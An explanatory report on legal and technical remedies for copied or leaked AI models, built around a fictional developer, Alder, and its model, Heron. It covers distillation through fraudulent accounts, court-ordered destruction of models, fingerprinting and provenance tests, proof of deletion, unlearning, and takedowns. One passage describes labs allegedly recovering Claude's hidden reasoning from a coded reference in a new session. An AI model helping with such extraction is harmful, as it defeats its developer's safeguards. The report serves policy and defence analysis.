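Revocation stops further transfers but does not by itself make Brightwater return what it has. The export rules do forbid anyone who knows that a violation has occurred from selling, transferring or using the item. A foreign company that depends on American chips would take that seriously, since BIS could cut off its supply. An anonymous volunteer would have less to fear, and once the weights were on a public website he could argue that the rules no longer covered them.

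### Copying a model through false accounts

A company can also use distillation to copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. Anthropic's terms forbid use from China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting round the ban by exchanging more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

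In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic added Alibaba to the laboratories it was accusing, citing more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September it was accusing seven laboratories, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for five of them.

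| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran a reselling service through a shell company. The laboratories mostly reached Claude through such resellers, which opened accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and used stolen API keys. Moonshot and DeepSeek are also accused of secretly passing their own customers' questions to Claude and saving the answers.

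Some of the alleged copying targeted the raw reasoning Claude produces before it answers. Anthropic hides this text and gives customers only a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through internet addresses, payment patterns and account details that matched the public profiles of staff. It has not published the underlying records, and no court has tested them. On 8 September, US security agencies made similar accusations against six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and Moonshot declined to comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows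 countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures.

That defence is partly convincing, because distillation is common and legal in itself. But it does not address the allegation about false accounts, which would matter most in a lawsuit.

### Could a court order the copied model destroyed?

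*Is China Stealing American AI?*, a Wall Street Journal guide reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that lawyers who advise AI companies said American developers could sue for breach of their terms of service. The lawyers warned that conclusive evidence would be hard to gather if the laboratories worked through foreign middlemen. A laboratory could argue that only the reseller had agreed to the terms. Even if Anthropic won, courts usually award money for breach of contract.

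The use of stolen API keys may support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which allows injunctions as well as damages. Breaking a website's terms is usually not enough. The claim would be stronger against a laboratory that came back under new names after Anthropic had told it to stop. But an injunction would most naturally forbid further access, and an order to destroy a model would go much further.

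Trade-secret law offers the best chance. The first obstacle is that Claude answers anyone who pays, so no single answer is a secret. A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a hacker's bot had collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a free public website. The court held that although each quote was public, taking so many with a bot could be an improper way to get at the secret database behind them. Claude has no database of answers, so Anthropic would have to explain exactly what the secret is. Claude's hidden reasoning is the obvious candidate, since the company tried to protect it and the laboratories allegedly used tricks to extract it.

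The laboratories would reply that they had reverse-engineered a product, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows. That defence normally requires having obtained the product honestly. A competitor that distilled Heron through an account in its own name would have a much stronger defence than one that used stolen keys, although both might have broken Alder's terms.

If Anthropic won, a judge could easily order the laboratory to delete the transcripts and stop training on them. An order to destroy the finished model would be much harder to justify. The judge would want to know how much Claude's output contributed to the model, and the number of exchanges is a poor measure of that. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Some American researchers, including OpenAI's Dean Ball, also think distillation is not the main reason for Chinese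 companies' recent advances, according to the Journal's guide. A laboratory could also point to Anthropic's own use of pirated books, though courts normally refuse an order because of such misconduct only when it is closely connected to the claim.

The best time for a court order is before the new model is released. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the company was still training, when a court could have frozen the model before anyone relied on it. But MiniMax is in China, where a lab has little reason to obey an American judge and the law restricts sending data to foreign courts.

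The US government could act without a lawsuit. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts American exports to the companies on it, was "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no such listing had followed by mid-October. In November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Blacklisting Alibaba could make its next model more expensive to train, but would leave the current one in use.

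### Copyright and the power to destroy copies

American copyright law explicitly allows a court to seize allegedly infringing copies during a case and, in its final judgment, to order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies that violated the owner's rights (17 U.S.C. 503). These powers also cover printing plates, master tapes and other articles used to reproduce such copies.

A model might fall under this power in two ways. A court could treat the weights as a copy of a song they have memorised, or treat the model as something like a printing plate if it can output the lyrics on request. European courts have split on whether a model can be a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of German song lyrics, even though the models stored them only as probability values, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright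 Law*. There is no report that the court ordered OpenAI to destroy the models. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it had never contained or stored a copy of a work, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*.

The largest American settlement, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not affect the models. Authors had sued over books that the company downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), the judge ruled in 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The ruling left the authors with a strong claim about the files but little basis for challenging the models.

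Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. According to the Authors Guild, it must also destroy the original downloaded files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Courthouse News reported a deadline of 30 days after final judgment.

One author objected that the settlement should require Anthropic to delete its AI models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the request for deletion in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July, because it went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The ruling does not decide whether a judge could order deletion after a trial, because a judge reviewing a settlement can approve or reject it but cannot add terms.

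In the order, the judge also noted Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released language models was trained on any part of either pirated dataset, but made no finding on it. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released commercially. The authors gave up claims over past copying and training but kept those about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025, so a later plaintiff could still ask for a model's destruction.

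As of early December 2026, no American court is publicly known to have ordered an AI model destroyed under section 503. That autumn, a federal appeals court ruled against a legal research start-up accused of copying material from the Westlaw database, but the company had already closed, so there was little left to destroy. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the dispute did not involve generative AI.

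Section 503 would be of little use to Alder in any case. It protects people whose works went into a model, such as the Bartz authors, but Alder would have to show that it owns a copyright in Heron itself. American copyright requires a human author, and software set the weights during training. Heron's answers also lack a human author, and the specialists in the Journal's guide doubted that a model's output counts as intellectual property like a book or a film. Alder does own the copyright in any code and manuals its engineers wrote and sent with the weights, so it could ask a court to order the destruction of Brightwater's copies of those.

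## Identifying copies and proving deletion

Investigators can recognise an exact copy of an AI model almost at once. They can often recognise an altered copy too, though with some risk of accusing the wrong person. A deletion order depends on recognising copies to establish which files it covers. Someone also has to check that those files are gone, but no technique can prove that a company has kept no copy.

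### File hashes

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice different files have different hashes. If the fictional developer Alder gives a judge the hashes of its model Heron's files, the judge can list them in a court order. Anyone can then hash the files on their own disks and compare the results with the list, without receiving a copy of Heron.

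Hash matching identifies only exact copies of a file. If a volunteer changes a single weight from 0.500 to 0.501, the model answers almost exactly as before, but the new file's hash bears no resemblance to the old one. Fine-tuning, compression and merging all change the weights, so Alder's list would match none of Heron-Law, Heron-Small or Heron-Duo. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hash. An order that lists only hashes would therefore cover the copy that the laboratory Brightwater posted online and miss nearly everything volunteers made from it.

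Hashing each table of weights separately helps a little, because fine-tuning only part of a model leaves the other tables unchanged. It does not help with adapters, because an adapter contains only changes to Heron's weights, not the weights themselves. A judge who wants the order to cover adapters has to name them in it.

### Fingerprints placed in advance

A developer can also train a model to give a peculiar reply to a secret question. Suppose Alder teaches Heron to answer a particular nonsense question with "seven copper lanterns". An unrelated model would almost never produce that phrase, so a single match is strong evidence of copying. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that such fingerprints still worked after quantization, and that most of the tested models kept them after further fine-tuning.

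Alder has to place the fingerprint before the weights leave its control. Revealing the question in court ends its secrecy, so Alder would want several fingerprints. It could also give each recipient's copy a different phrase, so that a leaked copy would point to Brightwater or to the hospital supplier Marsh Health.

### Comparing answers

Some tests need no preparation, because a fine-tuned model tends to keep making the same choices as its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that uses only a model's answers. Suppose Alder suspects that a chatbot called Plover is a fine-tuned Heron. The tester picks short pieces of text that could continue in many ways and records the next word that Heron and Plover each choose. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it the same way. The tester then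 gives the same prompts to several unrelated models, called controls, to find out how often Plover agrees with a model it does not come from.

Suppose the tester uses 500 prompts, and the control most like Plover agrees with it on 40% of them. If Heron were no closer to Plover than that, the two would agree on about 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 11 (√(500 × 0.4 × 0.6)) due to the random choice of prompts. Heron and Plover actually agree on 275, or 55%. That is 75 more than expected, a z-score of about 6.8 (75 ÷ 11). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred billion tries.

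This calculation treats the 40% as exact, but it is an estimate from 500 prompts. Accounting for that uncertainty lowers z to about 4.7, or odds of roughly one in a million. Nikolić and colleagues also require the suspected parent to beat every control, and they set a stricter threshold when there are more controls.

The result rules out luck but does not establish copying, because two models may agree if their developers trained them on similar data for the same job. If Plover and Heron are both medical models and the controls are general chatbots, 40% is the wrong baseline. Suppose unrelated medical models typically agree with Plover on 53% of prompts. The tester should then expect 265 matches, and 275 gives a z-score of only 0.9, which is not evidence of copying. Even a high score against the right baseline cannot show which model came first or whether both descend from a third, and Plover's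 maker might have a licence.

When Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face, it was unreliable with poor controls. On the more varied collection, with only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the models it flagged as derived actually were. With all 57 controls and 500 prompts, 95% of flagged models were derived, but the test found only 56% of the derived models. On the other collection, of general-purpose models, every flagged model was derived, and the test found 81% of the derived models. With 3,000 prompts, the test found more derived models in both collections but also produced more false positives. None of the models had more than four billion weights, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

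### How often the tests accuse the wrong model

Researchers usually score newer tests by the share of derived models they catch while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of unrelated ones. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) has the best published result, using a test based on a model's characteristic mistakes. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in the same way and that an unrelated model usually answers differently. The suspect model answers each question four times, with the options in a different order. This caught 87.8% of related pairs, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. Four older tests, including that of Nikolić and colleagues, caught between 7% and 19% of the same pairs.

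Much of that gap came from formatting. Half of the parents received plain text, while most suspects received text laid out as a chat, which made the older tests less accurate. When every model received plain text, the best older test caught 81.6% and the new one 89.8%.

A second 2026 paper, *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues), reports a much weaker result. Its test misspells a few words in each prompt and compares how the two models' answers shift. On a benchmark of 149 suspect versions, it caught 40%, more than any other test that needs only a model's answers and no training beforehand. A test with access to the models' internal calculations caught 63%. The two papers used different models, so their figures do not show which test is better. A court should therefore ask how a test performed on models like the ones in dispute.

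A 1% false-positive rate is tolerable when testing one suspected copy but too high for searching a large collection of models. Suppose Alder ran the test, which detects 87.8% of descendants at that rate, on all 1.86 million Hugging Face models that Laufer and colleagues mapped, and Heron had 146 descendants there, as many as IBM's Granite 3.1. The test would find about 128 of them and wrongly flag about 18,600 other models, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be descendants. But if other evidence already gave Plover a one-in-ten chance of being a copy, a positive result would raise that to about 91%. Zhang and colleagues say their test should not be the sole basis for enforcement, and they did not try it on deliberately disguised models.

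One kind of test can distinguish a model's descendants from independent models trained on similar data. Developers normally shuffle their training examples, and a model predicts the examples it saw late in training slightly better than the early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model also predicts the parent's later examples better. An independent model has no connection to that random order, even if its developer used exactly the same texts. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of such a match arising by chance was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The same paper found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its true descendant, so simply comparing answers could mistake an independent model for a copy.

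To use this test, Alder would have to know the order in which Heron was trained on its data. An outside expert would need at least part of that information to check the result, and developers are often reluctant to disclose training data.

### Heavily altered and distilled models

Tests that inspect a model's weights or internal calculations are generally more reliable than tests that use only its answers, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because answers vary from one run to the next. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's weights, so it could run the more reliable tests. A private company like Alder would usually need a court order to get the weights.

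Simple comparisons of weights become less reliable the more a model has been changed. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found clear drops in similarity for some heavily fine-tuned models, and *AttnDiff* (2026) found that such comparisons broke down after heavy pruning. Both papers propose methods that compare how models process text, and these kept similarity scores close to 1, the maximum. A high score is useful only if unrelated models score clearly lower, so an expert should report both scores. Tests built for text models can also fail on other kinds of model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several such tests were poor at identifying models that handle both images and text.

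Distillation is harder to detect because a distilled model like Wren contains none of Heron's weights. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes models it calls "distilled", but those kept their parent's weights and were then trained on another model's answers, so the 87.8% figure does not apply to Wren.

Alder could have prepared for this by watermarking Heron's answers. A watermark makes a model slightly more likely to use certain words in certain contexts, too subtly for a reader to notice, and a student trained on enough of its text learns the same pattern. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged 79% and 81% of the texts written by two such students, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked models. Watermarking can make the answers worse, but Xu and Robey's method in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reduces this loss of quality by choosing the words most likely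 to leave a trace in a student.

A watermark would show that Wren was trained on Heron's text, but the competitor might say it collected that text from public websites where customers had posted it. Alder would still need its account records to show that the competitor got the text directly from Heron.

### What proof of deletion consists of

If a court orders Alder to delete Heron, it first needs an inventory of every copy, with its hash, its location and the person responsible for it. The inventory would cover the servers that answer customers, backups, copies held by outside testers, and checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that ordinary training practice makes this harder by producing many copies. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) warns that clearing training data from one store does not establish that none remains in backups,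 caches or checkpoints, and the same is true of copies of a model.

Storage systems can log who read, copied or erased each file, but Alder controls its own logs and could edit them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a similar weakness in the training records that some researchers have proposed as proof of unlearning. The model's owner can swap entries and still pass the check. The court could ask Alder's cloud company for its own logs. It could also make Alder send an outsider a daily hash of its logs, so that any later edit would be detectable.

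Some processors can sign a report confirming that they loaded a particular program, such as one that erases files. According to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), most of these processors have too little protected memory for a large AI model. Each report also covers only the machine that produced it.

An officer of the company then certifies the deletion under oath, as the FTC's deletion orders required. A useful certificate identifies the erased files by hash and gives the date and method of deletion. The certificate still needs checking, and no outside check of the one Clarifai gave the FTC is publicly known.

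An auditor can test the certificate by comparing the inventory with cloud bills, interviewing engineers, and searching disks for the listed hashes and for large unexplained files. The auditor can also run a provenance test on Alder's later models, since a match would mean that Alder had kept Heron or failed to declare a descendant. This test needs data collected from Heron before its deletion. With the method of Zhang and colleagues, that data would be the 40 questions and Heron's wrong answers, so the auditor would not need to keep Heron itself.

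Encryption makes deletion easier to prove. If Alder encrypted every stored copy of Heron, destroying the key would make them all useless, including forgotten backups. The auditor would then have to account only for the key and any unencrypted copies on running servers.

### Why nobody can rule out a hidden copy

Copying a file doesn't change the original, and a copy on an unplugged drive affects nothing an auditor can inspect. *Proving Erasure* (2019) makes the general point that a server cannot prove it kept no backup, because copying ordinary digital information is undetectable. Alder's logs might show a suspicious transfer, but finding none in them would not show that none took place.

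The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so even a country that had deleted a dangerous model might be unable to convince its rivals that it had. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore argues that governments should prevent the training of such models rather than count on deleting them later.

Cryptographers have found two partial exceptions. In a proof of secure erasure, an examiner fills a device's entire memory with random data and then asks the device to return it. The device can do so only if it has overwritten everything else. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) notes that this works only under an assumption about how much memory the device has. An examiner could use the method to confirm that no copy remained on one of Brightwater's servers, but not that Brightwater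 had no copy on a separate drive.

The other exception uses quantum physics. In general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) showed that a recipient of information encrypted in such states can prove that it has given up any chance of reading the information. This would not help with Heron, because the proof covers only information the recipient has not yet decrypted, and anyone who runs Heron on today's computers already has the weights in ordinary, copyable form.

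A deletion order therefore works mainly by making a hidden copy risky to keep and hard to sell. If Alder secretly kept Heron and offered it under another name, a customer or regulator could run a provenance test on it. If Alder used it only internally, for example to write training data for other models, it would most likely be discovered through an employee's report.

### Alternatives to destroying the model

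A court may prefer to remove the effects of unlawful data from a model and let the developer keep the rest. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), which Achille, Kearns and colleagues wrote while working at Amazon's cloud business, sets out the main ways to do this.

| Method | When the developer must act | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Afterwards | Trains a new model without the data | Costs as much as the first time |
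| Unlearning | Afterwards | Adjusts the finished weights | Cannot guarantee removal |
| Split training | Before training | Trains separate sub-models on separate portions of the data | Less accurate model |
| Differential privacy | During training | Adds noise so that no small part of the data has a noticeable effect | Lower quality, and weak protection for large groups of data |
| Dataset emulation | Before training | Trains on an artificial imitation of the data | Much less accurate model |

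Retraining gives the most certainty, but retraining Heron would cost Alder about $300 million. Achille and colleagues add that even a model retrained on the same data can behave differently enough to break products built on the old one.

Removing data can take less computation if the developer planned for it by splitting the training. Suppose Alder had divided its data for Heron 2 into twenty portions, trained a sub-model on each and combined their answers. If all the questions from misled hospitals were in one portion, Alder could drop that sub-model and keep the other nineteen. If they were spread across all twenty, it would have to retrain everything. In one set of image-recognition experiments, the version that used the least computation removed an example with 0.3% of the computation of full retraining, but the models made more mistakes.

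These methods assume that someone knows which data to remove. No one has a list of the data behind a dangerous ability, because a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent may have learned much of it from ordinary chemistry textbooks. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler version of the problem, in which someone asks for a model to stop reproducing a song or a book. The requester cannot know which passages and quotations, among trillions of words, taught the model the text. One way of choosing the data to remove suppressed the unwanted text almost completely but also damaged the model's other output.

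"Unlearning" is also a loose term. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term, reserves it for changes that leave a model practically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. By that definition, the model must also lose any useful skill it got only from that data, and anything less is suppression. If a judge ordered Alder to make Heron "unlearn" nerve agents without defining the result, Alder could add suppression and say that it had complied.

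### Whether unlearned abilities come back

Recent evidence suggests that current unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than delete it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal calculations before and after unlearning. They had hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the model's layers, and the differences appeared near the end, where the model turns its calculations into words. The paper concludes that the underlying knowledge was largely intact.

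Suppressed material can also return without anyone trying to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that, after further training on harmless and only loosely related text, reproduced what they were supposed to have forgotten. Customers and volunteers often fine-tune models on harmless text, so a hospital supplier could bring back a dangerous ability without knowing it.

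Testing for this is difficult. A common check is whether a model still treats the deleted examples as familiar. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) warns that a score no better than guessing may not mean the deletion worked, and proposes first checking the test against a model retrained without the data. That is practical for a small round of fine-tuning, which the paper studied, but for Heron it would mean paying for the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found that the choice of recovery test can change which method looks best.

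Unlearning is therefore a better substitute for deletion when the developer hosts the model. If Alder keeps Heron on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune it, outsiders cannot retrain it, and Alder can suspend it if the ability reappears. Alder loses both protections once it hands over the weights. Before release, testers would have to look for the ability both in the model as it stands and after the kinds of further training that customers normally do.

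A judge who accepted a version of Heron with the ability unlearned would also have to order Alder to delete the original and the checkpoints that still have the ability. Alder would have to produce the same inventory, logs and certificate for those files as for a full deletion, and the court still could not rule out a hidden copy.

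## Enforcement against copies already distributed

Once the laboratory Brightwater posts the weights of Alder's model Heron online, an order against Alder or Brightwater removes only the copies those two hold. To reach the others, an authority has to act against the websites that offer the files, then the services and companies that run the model, and finally the people who keep a copy at home. Each group is harder to find than the one before, and fewer laws apply to it.

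### Websites that offer the files

Copyright is the quickest tool in the United States. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website does not owe damages for what its users upload if it promptly removes a file after the copyright owner complains. No judge has to approve the complaint. An uploader who disagrees can send a counter-notice, and the site then restores the file within 14 business days unless the owner sues.

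Meta sent DMCA takedown requests after its LLaMA models leaked. It had offered the models on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on Hugging Face and GitHub. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

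In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about a GitHub project called llama-dl. Its agent alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice did not affect copies of Meta's LLaMA model on BitTorrent. In June two US senators wrote that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

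Meta's claim might not have survived a challenge. The GitHub account behind llama-dl outlined a counter-notice arguing that nobody can own the copyright in a neural network trained on public data. If anyone had pursued that argument, Meta would have had to sue or let the files return. Alder would face the same problem, since it probably owns no copyright in Heron's weights. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a DMCA notice can owe damages, so Alder would be safer complaining only about its own code and manuals. A user could then repost the weights alone.

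Trade-secret law gives Alder its best claim against Brightwater but is nearly useless against the websites. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American sites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property law, but Congress specified that the 2016 trade-secret act does not count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes. Section 230 would also hinder a state that tried to make a site remove Heron because it was unsafe. Many sites would still remove the model voluntarily if Alder showed them a court's finding that Brightwater had no right to post it.

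European authorities have more direct powers. Under Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national court or agency can order a hosting company to act against specific illegal content, and the company must report what it did. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting company of illegal content. If the notice makes the illegality clear and the company does nothing, it can lose its protection from liability. These rules apply to American sites that serve Europeans. However, a European Commission request that a developer withdraw a model may not make the model's weights "illegal content", since the request binds only the developer.

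An order from one country may also be unenforceable in another. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court told Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, because the company was selling products based on a rival's trade secrets. Google challenged the order in a federal court in California, which held that it could not be enforced in the United States because it conflicted with Section 230.

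### Stable Diffusion 1.5 returns

A model can reappear on the same website that removed it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an index of online images used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), contained links to sexual images of children. The report's author, David Thiel, urged legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for download (Fortune, 2023).

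LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline immediately, but the model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway, the company that had posted version 1.5 there, deleted it on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still available. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

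By 7 September a group of volunteers had put a copy of the deleted model back on Hugging Face. The copy's download counter, which normally covers the previous month, showed 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Software often fetches the files automatically, so far fewer people were using the model, but it was clearly still popular. In the Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked how to get the deleted version, and another user gave the address of the copy.

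Runway's deletion failed for legal reasons more than technical ones. The model's licence let anyone redistribute it, so Runway had no grounds for a copyright complaint against the volunteers. Another archive, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, says its file has the same hash as Runway's original, so Hugging Face could have found it with a simple automatic comparison. But American law does not require sites to search for copies of files they have removed, and the Digital Services Act forbids European governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

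Hugging Face's practice was also to wait for a formal legal request. In an earlier dispute over rights to the same model, it marked the page as disputed in the meantime, as recorded in its *Legal issue(s)*. An order requiring hosts to block every later upload of the same files would have kept out these exact copies. Blocking altered versions would require the less certain tests for identifying a model's descendants.

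### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

In early 2025 several governments acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which offers a chatbot app and publishes its models' weights. Most were worried about personal data, because the app stores users' questions and uploaded files on servers in China.

Italy's privacy regulator acted first, sending DeepSeek a formal request for information on 28 January and giving it 20 days to reply. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores within a day, but people who had already installed it could still use it and other Europeans could still download it, according to The Star's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025). The regulator then blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data.

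DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in mid-February after admitting that it had neglected some of the country's privacy rules. People who already had the app kept it, and the authorities could only advise them not to enter personal information (Fortune, 2025). Downloads resumed at the end of April (Insurance Journal, 2026). Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek from government use.

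A regulator that cannot enforce its demands against a developer can ask app stores to block the developer's app. DeepSeek has no office in the EU. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked it on 6 May to remove its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June the Commissioner sent Apple and Google notices under Article 16, leaving each company to decide whether to block the app. Insurance Journal's list, compiled half a year later, records the request but no removal.

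Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions this use of Article 16 because it requires Apple and Google to judge a complex privacy dispute. Non-binding notices could also lead to an app being treated as illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. App stores would find a false safety assurance even harder to judge, because they would have to determine whether the developer's tests were sound.

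CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building* (2026) notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours while the model's weights stayed available on Hugging Face, and treats this as a failure of European enforcement. That is a little unfair to the regulators, because the Italian and German complaints were about data sent to China, and someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends none. If the problem had been that the model gave dangerous instructions, however, banning the app would have left most of the danger in place.

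The bans also did not make the models less popular. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites a US government finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### Clouds and services that run the model

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They send their questions to a company that runs the model, often through OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models. DeepSeek's share of the text processed through OpenRouter rose from about 9% in January 2026 to 18% in June, according to Li (2026), in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. This use is much easier to stop than use on private machines because it depends on identifiable companies with addresses and bank accounts.

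Suppose an American start-up called Fennel offers Heron to paying customers on rented Amazon servers. Alder could sue Fennel for using a trade secret once Fennel knew that Brightwater had leaked it. An injunction would bind Fennel and anyone who knew of the order and helped Fennel break it, so Amazon would have a strong reason to close the account. Without the order, Amazon might not know what Fennel was running, because cloud companies do not normally inspect customers' files.

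Export law would cover less, because the Commerce Department could require Fennel to get a licence before sending the weights abroad, but ordinary use by American customers involves no export. The government would need another law to close Fennel's whole service over safety. NTIA's *Recommendations* mention that the government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites under existing or new statutes, but do not examine whether the existing ones would suffice.

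Trump administration officials discussed an executive order that would make American companies meet security requirements and accept liability if they hosted Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that if the risk scared off the big cloud companies, start-ups would move to "sketchier providers". Zhou found that by mid-October Washington had turned to procurement bans and technical defences instead of a general ban.

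A foreign cloud company could ignore an American order. If Fennel moved to one in a country that did not recognise the order, Alder would have to start again in that country's courts. The US government could still pressure the company, which probably buys American chips.

### Companies that use the model

Governments have the most power over companies that want to sell to them. On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. The order became public on 20 October. It also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

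The order requires civilian agencies' contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used anything built with DeepSeek in their federal work, and to report what they find within three business days. This makes the companies responsible for tracing copies, and they know their own systems better than the government does. But a company may not know which models its suppliers' models were built from, since most models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent model.

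Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. In its *Sanctions Update* (2026), Steptoe expects the order to have a wider effect than its wording requires, because technology companies seeking federal contracts may avoid DeepSeek's models entirely. The stated reasons again concern data sent to China. The order does not distinguish between the app and a copy of the weights on an agency's own machine, even though the local copy would send DeepSeek no data.

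A private company with no federal contracts has no such duty, and may lose a lot by giving up a model. Li describes Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up whose bill for Anthropic's models had exceeded the combined salaries of more than two dozen employees. Switching to DeepSeek's open-weight V4 cut the cost of running its AI by 90%. In July, 179 American founders and companies urged the White House to keep open-weight models available, including foreign ones.

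In June 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs in the United States and, from the end of September, from sending updates to existing customers. Customers could legally keep the software, but the ban still worked because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Model weights need no updates, so a company could go on using Heron for years after everyone had stopped supplying it.

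### Private machines

Nobody else can see a hobbyist running a model at home, but Alder can trace some people while they are sharing the files, because BitTorrent reveals the internet addresses of everyone taking part. It would then have to ask a court to order internet providers to name these customers, and sue them one at a time. The American record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people for sharing songs between 2003 and 2008, then gave up while illegal sharing was still widespread.

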